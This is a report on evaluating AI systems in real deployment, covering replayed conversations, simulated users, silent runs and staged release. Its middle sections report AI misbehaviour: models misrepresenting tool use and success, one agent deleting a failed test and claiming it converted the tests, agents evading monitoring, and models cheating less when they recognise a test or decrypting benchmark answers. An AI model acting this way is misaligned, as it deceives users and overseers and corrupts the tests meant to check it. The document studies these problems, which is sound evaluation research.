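Ordinary monitoring records what happens while people are using the tool. It can show that alerts have become less frequent or that an input has changed, but identifying these problems requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool, which the log doesn't contain. Alerts could fall because care improved, because staff wrote notes to avoid triggering them, or because patients were healthier. Complaints are also an unreliable guide, since users tend to send less feedback as a system becomes routine. To find out why alerts fell, evaluators need part of the work to be done without the tool.

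To create a held-out group, the hospital hides the tool's output for a random sample of patients and compares the tool's predictions with what happens to them. Alerts cannot change these patients' treatment, so a fall in sensitivity among them points to real drift. The sample has to be large. If a hospital with 10,000 patients a month holds out 5% of them and 2% deteriorate, the held-out group includes only ten patients a month who deteriorate. The margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is then about 25 points, and still 7 points after a year. Ansari and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that hiding a tool's output may put patients at risk once the tool is part of standard care. A held-out group of patients also doesn't reveal whether doctors are losing skill, because the same doctors treat both groups.

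In a **staggered introduction**, clinics start using the tool on different dates, ideally chosen at random, so that those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose detection without AI falls from 28% to 22% at clinics using the tool and, over the same months, from 28% to 25% at clinics still waiting. About 3 points of the fall are due to the AI, and the other 3 to something that affected all the clinics, such as a suspended screening programme. The comparison ends when the last clinic starts, so detecting slow effects requires long gaps between start dates.

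In a long trial with a withdrawal period, researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for, say, six months, then switch it off for everyone and compare the two groups. The doctors who never had AI show how much skill the others would have gained or lost through ordinary practice. A difference that disappears within days was probably a habit, while one that lasts for months more likely means that the doctors who used AI lost a skill. Such trials are hard to run with popular tools, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI.

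Hospitals can combine these designs, but they need to plan them before the tool is in routine use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model in silent runs, but could not because the hospitals already depended on both for patient care.

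## Replayed conversations, simulated users and AI systems that recognise tests

Live use reveals problems that benchmarks and user studies miss, but by then people may already depend on the system. Developers can look for some of these problems earlier by testing a new system on material from a real deployment, such as past conversations or incoming cases, without letting its output reach anyone.

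### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. It introduced this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full method is set out by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

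1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another AI model, with fixed instructions, grades the replies for each listed kind. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is the forecast.
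5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

If the grader finds 60 false claims of finished work in 300,000 new replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000, with a sampling margin of about 5 either way. OpenAI's usual safety tests can't provide this rate directly. One of them, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave, so a model's failure rate on it is far higher than in ordinary use.

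The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for a company that uses ChatGPT to read contracts.

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. These are six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

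| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic in its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times the typical one.

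A simpler forecast is that each category's rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and did no better overall. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it came closer in 8 of 11. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

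The GPT-5.4 results above come from forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release and before they improved the simulation. That set did not do significantly better than either the no-change guess or Challenging Prompts.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

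A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service (for example, a web search returns something different) or because users send the new model different messages from those they sent the previous one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to the user messages from its own real conversations. Any difference beyond chance between the replayed and real misbehaviour rates comes from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with one based on the previous model's conversations, which isolates the effect of the change in messages.

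The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't know what users will ask next month. However, all four models were versions of the same chat service. If a release lets ChatGPT manage a bank account for the first time, last month's conversations will contain few requests of that kind.

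OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million messages a day would produce 500 failures daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For rare but serious failures, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke them.

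Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, because the audit has to identify it as a problem. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind with at least ten examples. In the roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies they checked, they could therefore expect to find only kinds that occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. The audit would have found calculator hacking before it reached the public in GPT-5.1. However, the team knows of no other new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, and they ran this test after they knew about calculator hacking, so there is still very little evidence of how well the audit finds misbehaviour that nobody knew about beforehand.

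Deployment Simulation provides realistic inputs and the new model's outputs, but not the user's response or the resulting outcome, because the person who wrote the message never sees the new reply. If the new model explains a wrong answer more persuasively, users may stop questioning it, but the replay would not show this. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so the replay doesn't test how the new model handles the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

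In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But the graders judged only the last reply, so this is weak evidence about problems that build up over weeks, such as a user coming to depend on a flattering model. The flattery in ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 was visible in individual replies, so a replay might still have caught it if OpenAI had told the grader to look for it.

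### Replaying the work of agents

An AI agent that edits files and runs programs is harder to replay, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the second model can return the same result, including any error message.

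To test the realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to chance. But GPT-5.4 also ran the simulation, and a judge based on the same model may overlook the same mistakes. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced similar rates of misbehaviour to the real sessions, which is more reassuring.

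The original session is less useful when the new agent takes a different approach, as a much more capable agent often will. The replay also leaves out the employee, who might have stopped the agent halfway or noticed that it was working on the wrong file.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with the real rates in ChatGPT.

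For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They can help show whether a problem is common or rare, but they're a weak basis for choosing between two models.

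Replaying old conversations can reveal new faults. Replayed WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model did this when people wrote the messages. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

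Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations to test how models behave. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This may be because everyday misbehaviour predicts serious misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores, too, may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

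Newer public data could help researchers test agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These figures describe agents already in use, but researchers could replay the same sessions with a new agent.

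### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes feedback from tests doubtful because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. If a model recognises a fraction a of test cases, misbehaves at rate t in those cases and at rate u in the others, then

measured rate = a·t + (1 − a)·u.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the measured rate is 1.4%, less than a third of the rate in real use. Adding more cases of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

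Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a conversation was a test or real use. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safety, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
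|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a better score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model mostly recognised tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

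A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly every AIME problem as a test, but its reasoning rarely mentioned how anyone would grade the answer. Whether a model thinks about being tested hardly matters in a maths test, since it should try to solve the problem either way, but it matters more in a test of whether the model will cheat. The figures in the last two columns may be too low, because a model can take something into account without writing it down.

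cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses results from a method that looks inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

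Awareness of being tested can also distort measurements of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Correct answers obtained this way don't measure how well the model searches the web.

### Changing what the model believes about the test

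Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by changing what they tell it and keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When an added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

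The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had flaws, but it cheated very little on most of the tasks designed as traps. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer who tested only with traps would overestimate the model's honesty.

A larger comparison by OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks, where they had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in similar decisions during real use.

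The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Suppose an agent in a test has to free up disk space and finds a folder marked "do not delete". It may delete the folder to finish the job if it thinks the test measures persistence, but will leave it alone if it thinks the test is about respecting restrictions. In real use, an agent has less reason to guess at a hidden purpose and may ask the user.

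This could also explain why one line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. The line said that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so Fable 5.2 may simply be more sensitive to being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the results, but it doesn't show that these beliefs explain the whole gap. Evaluators often choose difficult situations, and a restriction in a test may be harder to interpret than a similar one in real work. These differences could produce a gap even if no agent suspected a test.

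Developers therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that models always behave better when tested. They can vary the stated purpose to see how far the score moves, and compare the results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests, but they rarely include the most dangerous situations. Evaluators have to invent scenarios for those, and models recognise invented scenarios as tests more easily.

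### Simulated users

Simulated users are programs that imitate people. Unlike a replay of old messages, they can continue a conversation after the new model replies. Developers can also run thousands of these conversations overnight.

A language model can sound like a real user without behaving like one. A model that receives the full text of a question tends to pass on all of it in clear sentences, whereas real people forget details, ask something slightly different and sometimes accept a wrong answer. A useful simulated user should therefore have a goal, only the knowledge the person would have, and the same tendency to make mistakes. Simulated users also need to differ from one another. Chang and colleagues warn that language models can produce biased or overly uniform imitations of people.

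A good simulator reproduces results from real people that its developers did not use to build it. Chang and colleagues could test this because their ChatBench study had produced thousands of real conversations. Their simulator receives a question, talks to the chatbot about it and gives an answer. They trained it on some of the conversations, then used it to predict how often people with a chatbot would answer other questions correctly. Training raised the correlation between predicted and real accuracy by 22 to 26 percentage points, depending on the version of the simulator.

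Chang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical formula, without simulated conversations, that combined how often people answered a question correctly on their own with how often the AI did. For people who could use the chatbot immediately, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with their real accuracy, accounting for about 40% of the variation between questions. For people who had to answer before using it, the correlation was 0.55. Anyone who builds a simulator should check that it does better than such a formula.

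Even a simulator that passes this test may fail with a new system. The ChatBench simulator was trained on data from paid workers using two chatbots, so it can't be expected to predict how people would respond to a much more persuasive chatbot, or how they would behave after a year of daily use.

A poor simulator can lead a developer to choose the wrong design. In the earlier example of alert fatigue, making the prescription assistant more sensitive reduced the number of correct warnings that doctors properly read from about 11 to 8 per 1,000 orders. With simulated doctors who never get tired and read 95% of all warnings, that number would rise from about 17 to 18, so the more sensitive version would look better. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure how real doctors react to false warnings and build that into the simulator.

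A simulated user's responses are guesses about how a real user would interpret the system's output and what they would decide. These guesses can be good when there is plenty of data on people doing the same task with a similar system, but they are least reliable for new kinds of system, where developers most need them.

### Silent runs

In a silent run of the prescription assistant, a hospital would hide its warnings from doctors for a month, then compare the warnings with the errors that pharmacists found.

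The assistant would receive each record as it was when the doctor signed the order, including any allergy field wrongly marked "none". A test on stored records could miss such an error if someone corrected the field later. The assistant would also have to handle slow connections and many orders arriving at once. Since hidden warnings can't change anyone's treatment, they would not distort the assistant's measured accuracy.

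Counting the errors that the assistant misses takes a lot of work. Suppose the hospital handles 20,000 orders in the month, of which 400 are dangerous. The assistant warns about 368 of these (92%) and about 980 safe orders. Pharmacists could review all 1,348 warnings, but the 32 missed errors are scattered among more than 18,000 orders without a warning. If the pharmacists checked a random 1,000 of those, they would find one or two errors on average, and usually between zero and four. Their estimate of the share of dangerous orders that the assistant catches would therefore usually fall anywhere from 83% to 100%. Checking a larger share of the orders for high-risk drugs would help, as long as the hospital corrected for the uneven sampling when calculating the rate.

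The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if a hidden warning concerns a patient in immediate danger, like the one who died after hidden alerts in the Kenyan study of AI Consult. A pharmacist could watch for the most serious warnings and step in, but the hospital would then need to analyse those patients separately, because the assistant would have influenced their care.

Agents are harder to run silently than assistants that only give advice, which can produce a warning and stop there. An agent that books appointments has to make the first booking before it gets the clinic's response, so a silent run would need simulated tools like OpenAI's.

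A silent run supplies real inputs, outputs and outcomes, but the outcomes come from care given without the system. The log may show that a warning would have appeared 20 seconds before the doctor signed, but not whether the doctor would have read it, or had already explained the prescription to the patient and would have been reluctant to change it.

### Field tests under partial control

Developers eventually have to let some people use a new system to observe how they respond to it, but can limit the risk by starting with a small group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not captured, and paused access.

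It then turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing, before restoring limited access. This was real use, so users could react to the model's behaviour. But employees of an AI company may notice a misbehaving agent sooner than most customers would, and may use it for different tasks.

Public programmes have tried to make such tests available to more organisations. In 2024 NIST, the US government's standards institute, launched ARIA, which combines tests of the model, attempts to make it fail, and field tests in which people use it as they normally would. ARIA's pilot used harmless substitutes for risky situations. In one, an assistant had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information. This lets the public take part safely, but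 people may try less hard to extract a spoiler than they would to extract a trade secret.

*Reality Check* (2025), a position paper, argues for a new approach to evaluation that focuses more on AI's longer-term effects on people and organisations, but does not test one. Schwartz and Waters (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University.

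FRAME plans to recruit large panels of people to use commercial AI systems remotely for assigned tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the systems. A "metrics hub" would turn these accounts into regular indicators of a system's usefulness, the extra work it causes and how well it handles varied use. Organisations could then compare systems without building their own tests or sharing private data. Waters uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work. FRAME would measure this variety, which benchmarks usually treat as noise.

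Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks provide abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots and user research provide contextual knowledge about one setting, while long studies across many sites provide systematic knowledge of how effects build up. Their third layer covers questions such as whether employees lose skills or whether a tool creates extra work for their colleagues.

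The planned panels seem better suited to the second layer. Participants would work remotely, with substitute tasks in place of high-risk ones, so FRAME would resemble a very large controlled user study. It could observe how many more kinds of people than most studies include read an answer and what they decide. It would still miss the later links, because no pharmacist has to carry out the decision and no patient takes the drug. Panellists can also stop using a bad tool at once, while a nurse may have to keep using the one the hospital bought. To find out how much these differences matter, FRAME could give the same systems to staff at a few sponsoring organisations and check whether the panels' results predicted what happened there.

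## Cost, speed, risk and the order in which to use the methods

Few developers can afford to use every method on every version of a system. The methods differ in price, how quickly they produce results, and who is harmed if the system fails.

### One product, two kinds of feedback

Hyperscribe, made by the American company Canvas Medical, listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested seven versions on a benchmark and also collected comments from clinicians using the product with patients.

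The benchmark has 823 cases, each with a transcript, the existing note and the patient's history. Of these, 736 come from real consultations with 168 patients, and an AI model wrote the other 87. For each case, two clinicians independently compared several Hyperscribe notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The team accepted a rubric only if an AI grader, scoring each note three times, always put the best note above the worst.

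Each version then wrote ten notes per case:

| Main change in the version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Finding instructions section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer AI models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
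| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median rose from 84% to about 95% with the newer models. Three earlier rounds of engineering had not changed it, although the last improved some of the weaker notes. Some notes are still very bad, which the median doesn't show. The standard deviation fell only from 33 points to 28, a spread that would result if about one note in ten still scored near zero and the rest scored around 95%.

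Clinicians sent 107 comments between September and December 2025, and some fit more than one theme. The last column of this table is a judgement based on how the benchmark works.

| Theme | Comments | Example | Could the rubrics catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or thin chart entries | 42 | A treatment plan of one sentence | Partly |
| Praise | 26 | Better capture of allergies | Often |
| Workflow and recording controls | 22 | No way to stop a paused recording | No |
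| Too much or too little detail | 18 | A note that almost transcribed the conversation | Partly, since clinicians' tastes differ |
| Wrong speaker | 8 | A father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's | Often |

Canvas Medical redesigned its recording controls after complaints that a clinician who had paused a recording had to resume it before stopping it. No rubric covered this problem, because each benchmark case starts from a finished transcript. The company also lists one patient's data appearing in another's record as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. A benchmark that tests each case separately could easily miss that too.

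Complaints about thin treatment plans are harder to interpret. The clinicians who wrote the rubrics said that treatment plans were difficult to turn into criteria, so the benchmark probably measured them poorly, even though users often complained about them. The team responded with a new data format and a new way of finding instructions, but neither changed the median score. Yet the complaints almost stopped after a release in November 2025. The changes may have fixed something that the rubrics barely measured, newer models may have reached users around the same time, or clinicians may have stopped writing in.

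The benchmark was much better for comparing versions. It showed that using smaller models for simple steps cut running costs by 20% to 30% without lowering the score, a finding that no clinician would have reported.

Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process works, but it is weak evidence because the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and they depend on who chose to comment. Four of the nine authors are employees or contractors of Canvas Medical, which paid for the work, and the other five helped to write the rubrics. The paper doesn't measure whether patients fared better.

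### What the feedback cost

Clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months, including training. Shah and colleagues put the cost at about $29.50 per clinician-written rubric and $0.02 per AI-written rubric. The $29.50 figure implies a wage of about $100 an hour, with the total divided among all 3,108 rubrics that passed the check. The benchmark uses only 1,646 of them, so the cost per clinician-written rubric in use was about $56.

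At that wage the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000, more than three times the $25,000 computing bill for all seven versions. Once the rubrics exist, testing another version costs about $3,600. Including the clinicians' time, the average cost was roughly $16,700 per version, but it would fall to about $5,400 if the company tested fifty. A benchmark like this therefore suits a developer who changes the product every few weeks better than a clinic that only wants to decide whether to buy it, since the clinic would bear the full cost of the rubrics for a single decision.

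AI can make the benchmark much cheaper, at some risk to its quality. A model that overlooks a drug interaction when writing a note may overlook it when writing the rubric as well. The AI-written cases cost about 3 cents each, compared with 43 cents for the real ones, but clinicians recognised 86% of them as artificial. Real patients and doctors interrupt each other and change the subject, while the artificial ones politely took turns. (Clinicians also mistook 37% of the real cases for artificial ones, so they were partly just suspicious.)

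User studies have no such economy of scale, because researchers have to pay people again for each new version. METR's first study of programmers covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 in pay. Field trials are even slower. The results of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult appeared almost a year after it ended.

Live comments have drawbacks, even though they look free by comparison. It took three months to collect 107 of them, and the clinicians and patients who ran into the faults bore the consequences.

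### The rule of three

The number of uses that someone must watch depends on the failure rate, p. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent uses, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, an observer therefore needs about 3/p uses. This is the rule of three.

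For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, that means 3,000 uses. A hospital with 20,000 prescriptions a month reaches that number in less than five days. For a failure that occurs once in 200,000 uses, the lower limit that OpenAI gives for its Deployment Simulation, it means 600,000 uses. The same hospital would need two and a half years to reach that number, and thirty hospitals of that size would need a month.

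These figures hold only if someone recognises every failure. If staff notice only one in ten, the hospital needs ten times as many uses. The cases also have to be independent. Hyperscribe's 823 cases would probably reveal any failure more common than about 1 in 270. But if a failure depends on something about the patient, such as a very long medication list, the effective sample size is closer to 168, the number of real patients, and the limit is about 1 in 56.

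Seeing a failure once is much easier than measuring its rate. With k observed failures, the margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the rate, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 100 failures. That takes about 100,000 uses when the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 20 million when it is 1 in 200,000. A benchmark with 100 examples of a rare situation can measure how often the system fails in it, but not how often the situation arises.

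### Matching methods to problems

In the table below, D means a method can discover a problem nobody had listed, M means it can measure the problem's frequency or size, and E means it can help explain the cause. "Live use" includes ratings, logs and observation at work.

| Problem | Benchmark | User study | Silent run | Live use | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output in common cases | D, M, E | D | D, M | D | M |
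| Rare failures | M, E (once known) | – | D, if long enough | D | – |
| Missing or false information in records | – | – | D, M | D, E | – |
| Misread, ignored or over-trusted advice | – | D, M, E | – | D, E | M |
| Bad timing and awkward controls | – | D, E | – | D, M, E | – |
| Extra work for colleagues | – | – | – | D, E | M |
| Changing inputs | – | – | D, M | D | – |
| Loss of skill | – | – | – | D | M, if long enough |
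| Effect on final outcomes | – | – | – | – | M |

These entries are judgements about typical studies, and a well-designed study can do better. Many of the dashes disappear once someone knows about the problem and can write a test for it.

Live use can reveal nearly everything in the table, but it shows how often a problem occurs only if the logs record both the failures and the total number of uses. Field trials are better suited to measuring problems than to discovering them, because investigators choose what to measure before the trial starts. A trial that counts only harm to patients will not reveal that the pharmacists now stay an hour late.

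### Deciding what to look for

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a step before any testing, called context specification. An organisation asks the people who will use, oversee or be affected by a system what matters to them, then turns their answers into things someone can observe. The resulting "Context Brief" records, for each question, whether the system's outputs are enough to answer it or whether someone has to watch the system in use.

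Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank applicants for jobs controlling trains. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or just creates rework. Busy recruiters might read only the applications at the top of the list, so the ranking would in effect determine the outcome. A test of the ranking's accuracy would not reveal this, so the operator would have to watch recruiters at work.

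The rail operator example is an illustration, so it can't show that the process leads to better decisions. Interviews mostly bring up worries people already have. But Holmes and colleagues point out that informal workarounds and time pressure rarely appear in documents, and talking to staff is a cheap way to learn about them. A developer who asked nurses how they get past the order form might hear about the false "none" in the allergy field before writing any test cases.

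### A workable order

For the prescription assistant, the order might be:

1. **Benchmark.** The developer runs every version and drops those that miss too many dangerous orders.
2. **User study.** A few dozen doctors review old orders with the best version.
3. **Silent run.** The assistant processes live orders for a month with its warnings hidden.
4. **Supervised use.** Doctors on one ward see the warnings, and a pharmacist checks each order before the drug leaves the pharmacy.
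5. **Staged release.** More wards get the assistant, as long as nothing crosses limits that the hospital set in advance.
6. **Field trial.** The hospital compares doctors or wards that have the assistant with others that do not.

The cheap methods come first because they can eliminate bad versions before anyone depends on them, but the order needn't be strict. If the hospital finishes the staged release before planning the trial, no wards will be left for comparison. Introducing the tool to wards one after another in random order avoids this, because the release then also serves as the trial. A low-stakes tool, such as one that drafts meeting invitations, could reasonably go straight from a benchmark to a staged release.

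Findings from later steps should become new test cases. Adding cases makes the benchmark's overall scores incomparable from month to month, so the developer can keep the original 500 cases as a fixed core and report the new ones separately. Hiding some of the live examples from the engineers also helps, because they might otherwise fix only those exact cases. A benchmark that consists mostly of old failures is useful for checking whether the system still makes the same mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary work.

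### Supervised use: a physician watching every chat

AMIE is a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Earlier tests used actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The analysis covers 98 of them, because two did not have the appointment as planned.

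A physician followed each chat live on a shared screen. The physician had to step in if someone seemed to be in danger, if the AI was upsetting the patient, if the conversation could lead to medical harm, or if the patient wanted to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The team paused after the first ten patients to read every transcript and found no reason to change the procedure.

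No physician had to stop a chat. Physicians stepped in to add something in three chats, once to ask a question that would rule out an emergency, once to advise when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it had placed a past operation in the future. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during those months, and 3% of them would be more than 40 visits.

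AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The study also revealed problems that actors with a script would probably not have caused. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit, and had to leave the study because it excluded pregnancy and mental health. The system had become so slow after 50 chats that the team switched to a faster model, which means the results mix two versions. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, so the quality of the summary could hardly have mattered for those patients.

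Supervision of this kind protects patients well, but it takes a physician's time for every chat, so it can't continue into routine use. It may also affect the results, since patients who know a doctor is watching may worry less about what the AI tells them. The participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients, and they had to use a computer instead of a phone. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

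### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small share of users and widens access only if nothing serious goes wrong. Once a fault appears, staging limits how many more failures happen before someone recognises and fixes it. Staging doesn't reduce the number of uses it takes for the fault to appear. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 orders takes 1,000 orders on average to appear, whether they come from one ward or the whole hospital.

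Suppose that takes two weeks. If the whole hospital uses the assistant, it will handle about 9,300 more orders in that time, with about nine more failures. If only 5% of orders go through the assistant, it will handle 470 more, with probably one more failure or none. But with the small release, the hospital would see the first failure after about a month, instead of about a day and a half with a full release.

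### Releasing earlier or later

The argument for releasing early is that delay also does harm. In the invented figures used so far, the hospital has 400 dangerous orders a month and the assistant averts about a quarter of the harm. Each month of further testing therefore allows about 100 dangerous doses that the assistant would have prevented. A hidden fault that harmed one patient in every 1,000 orders would harm 20 patients a month. On those numbers, the hospital should not wait. Many faults also appear only in live use, so more benchmarking may reveal little about them.

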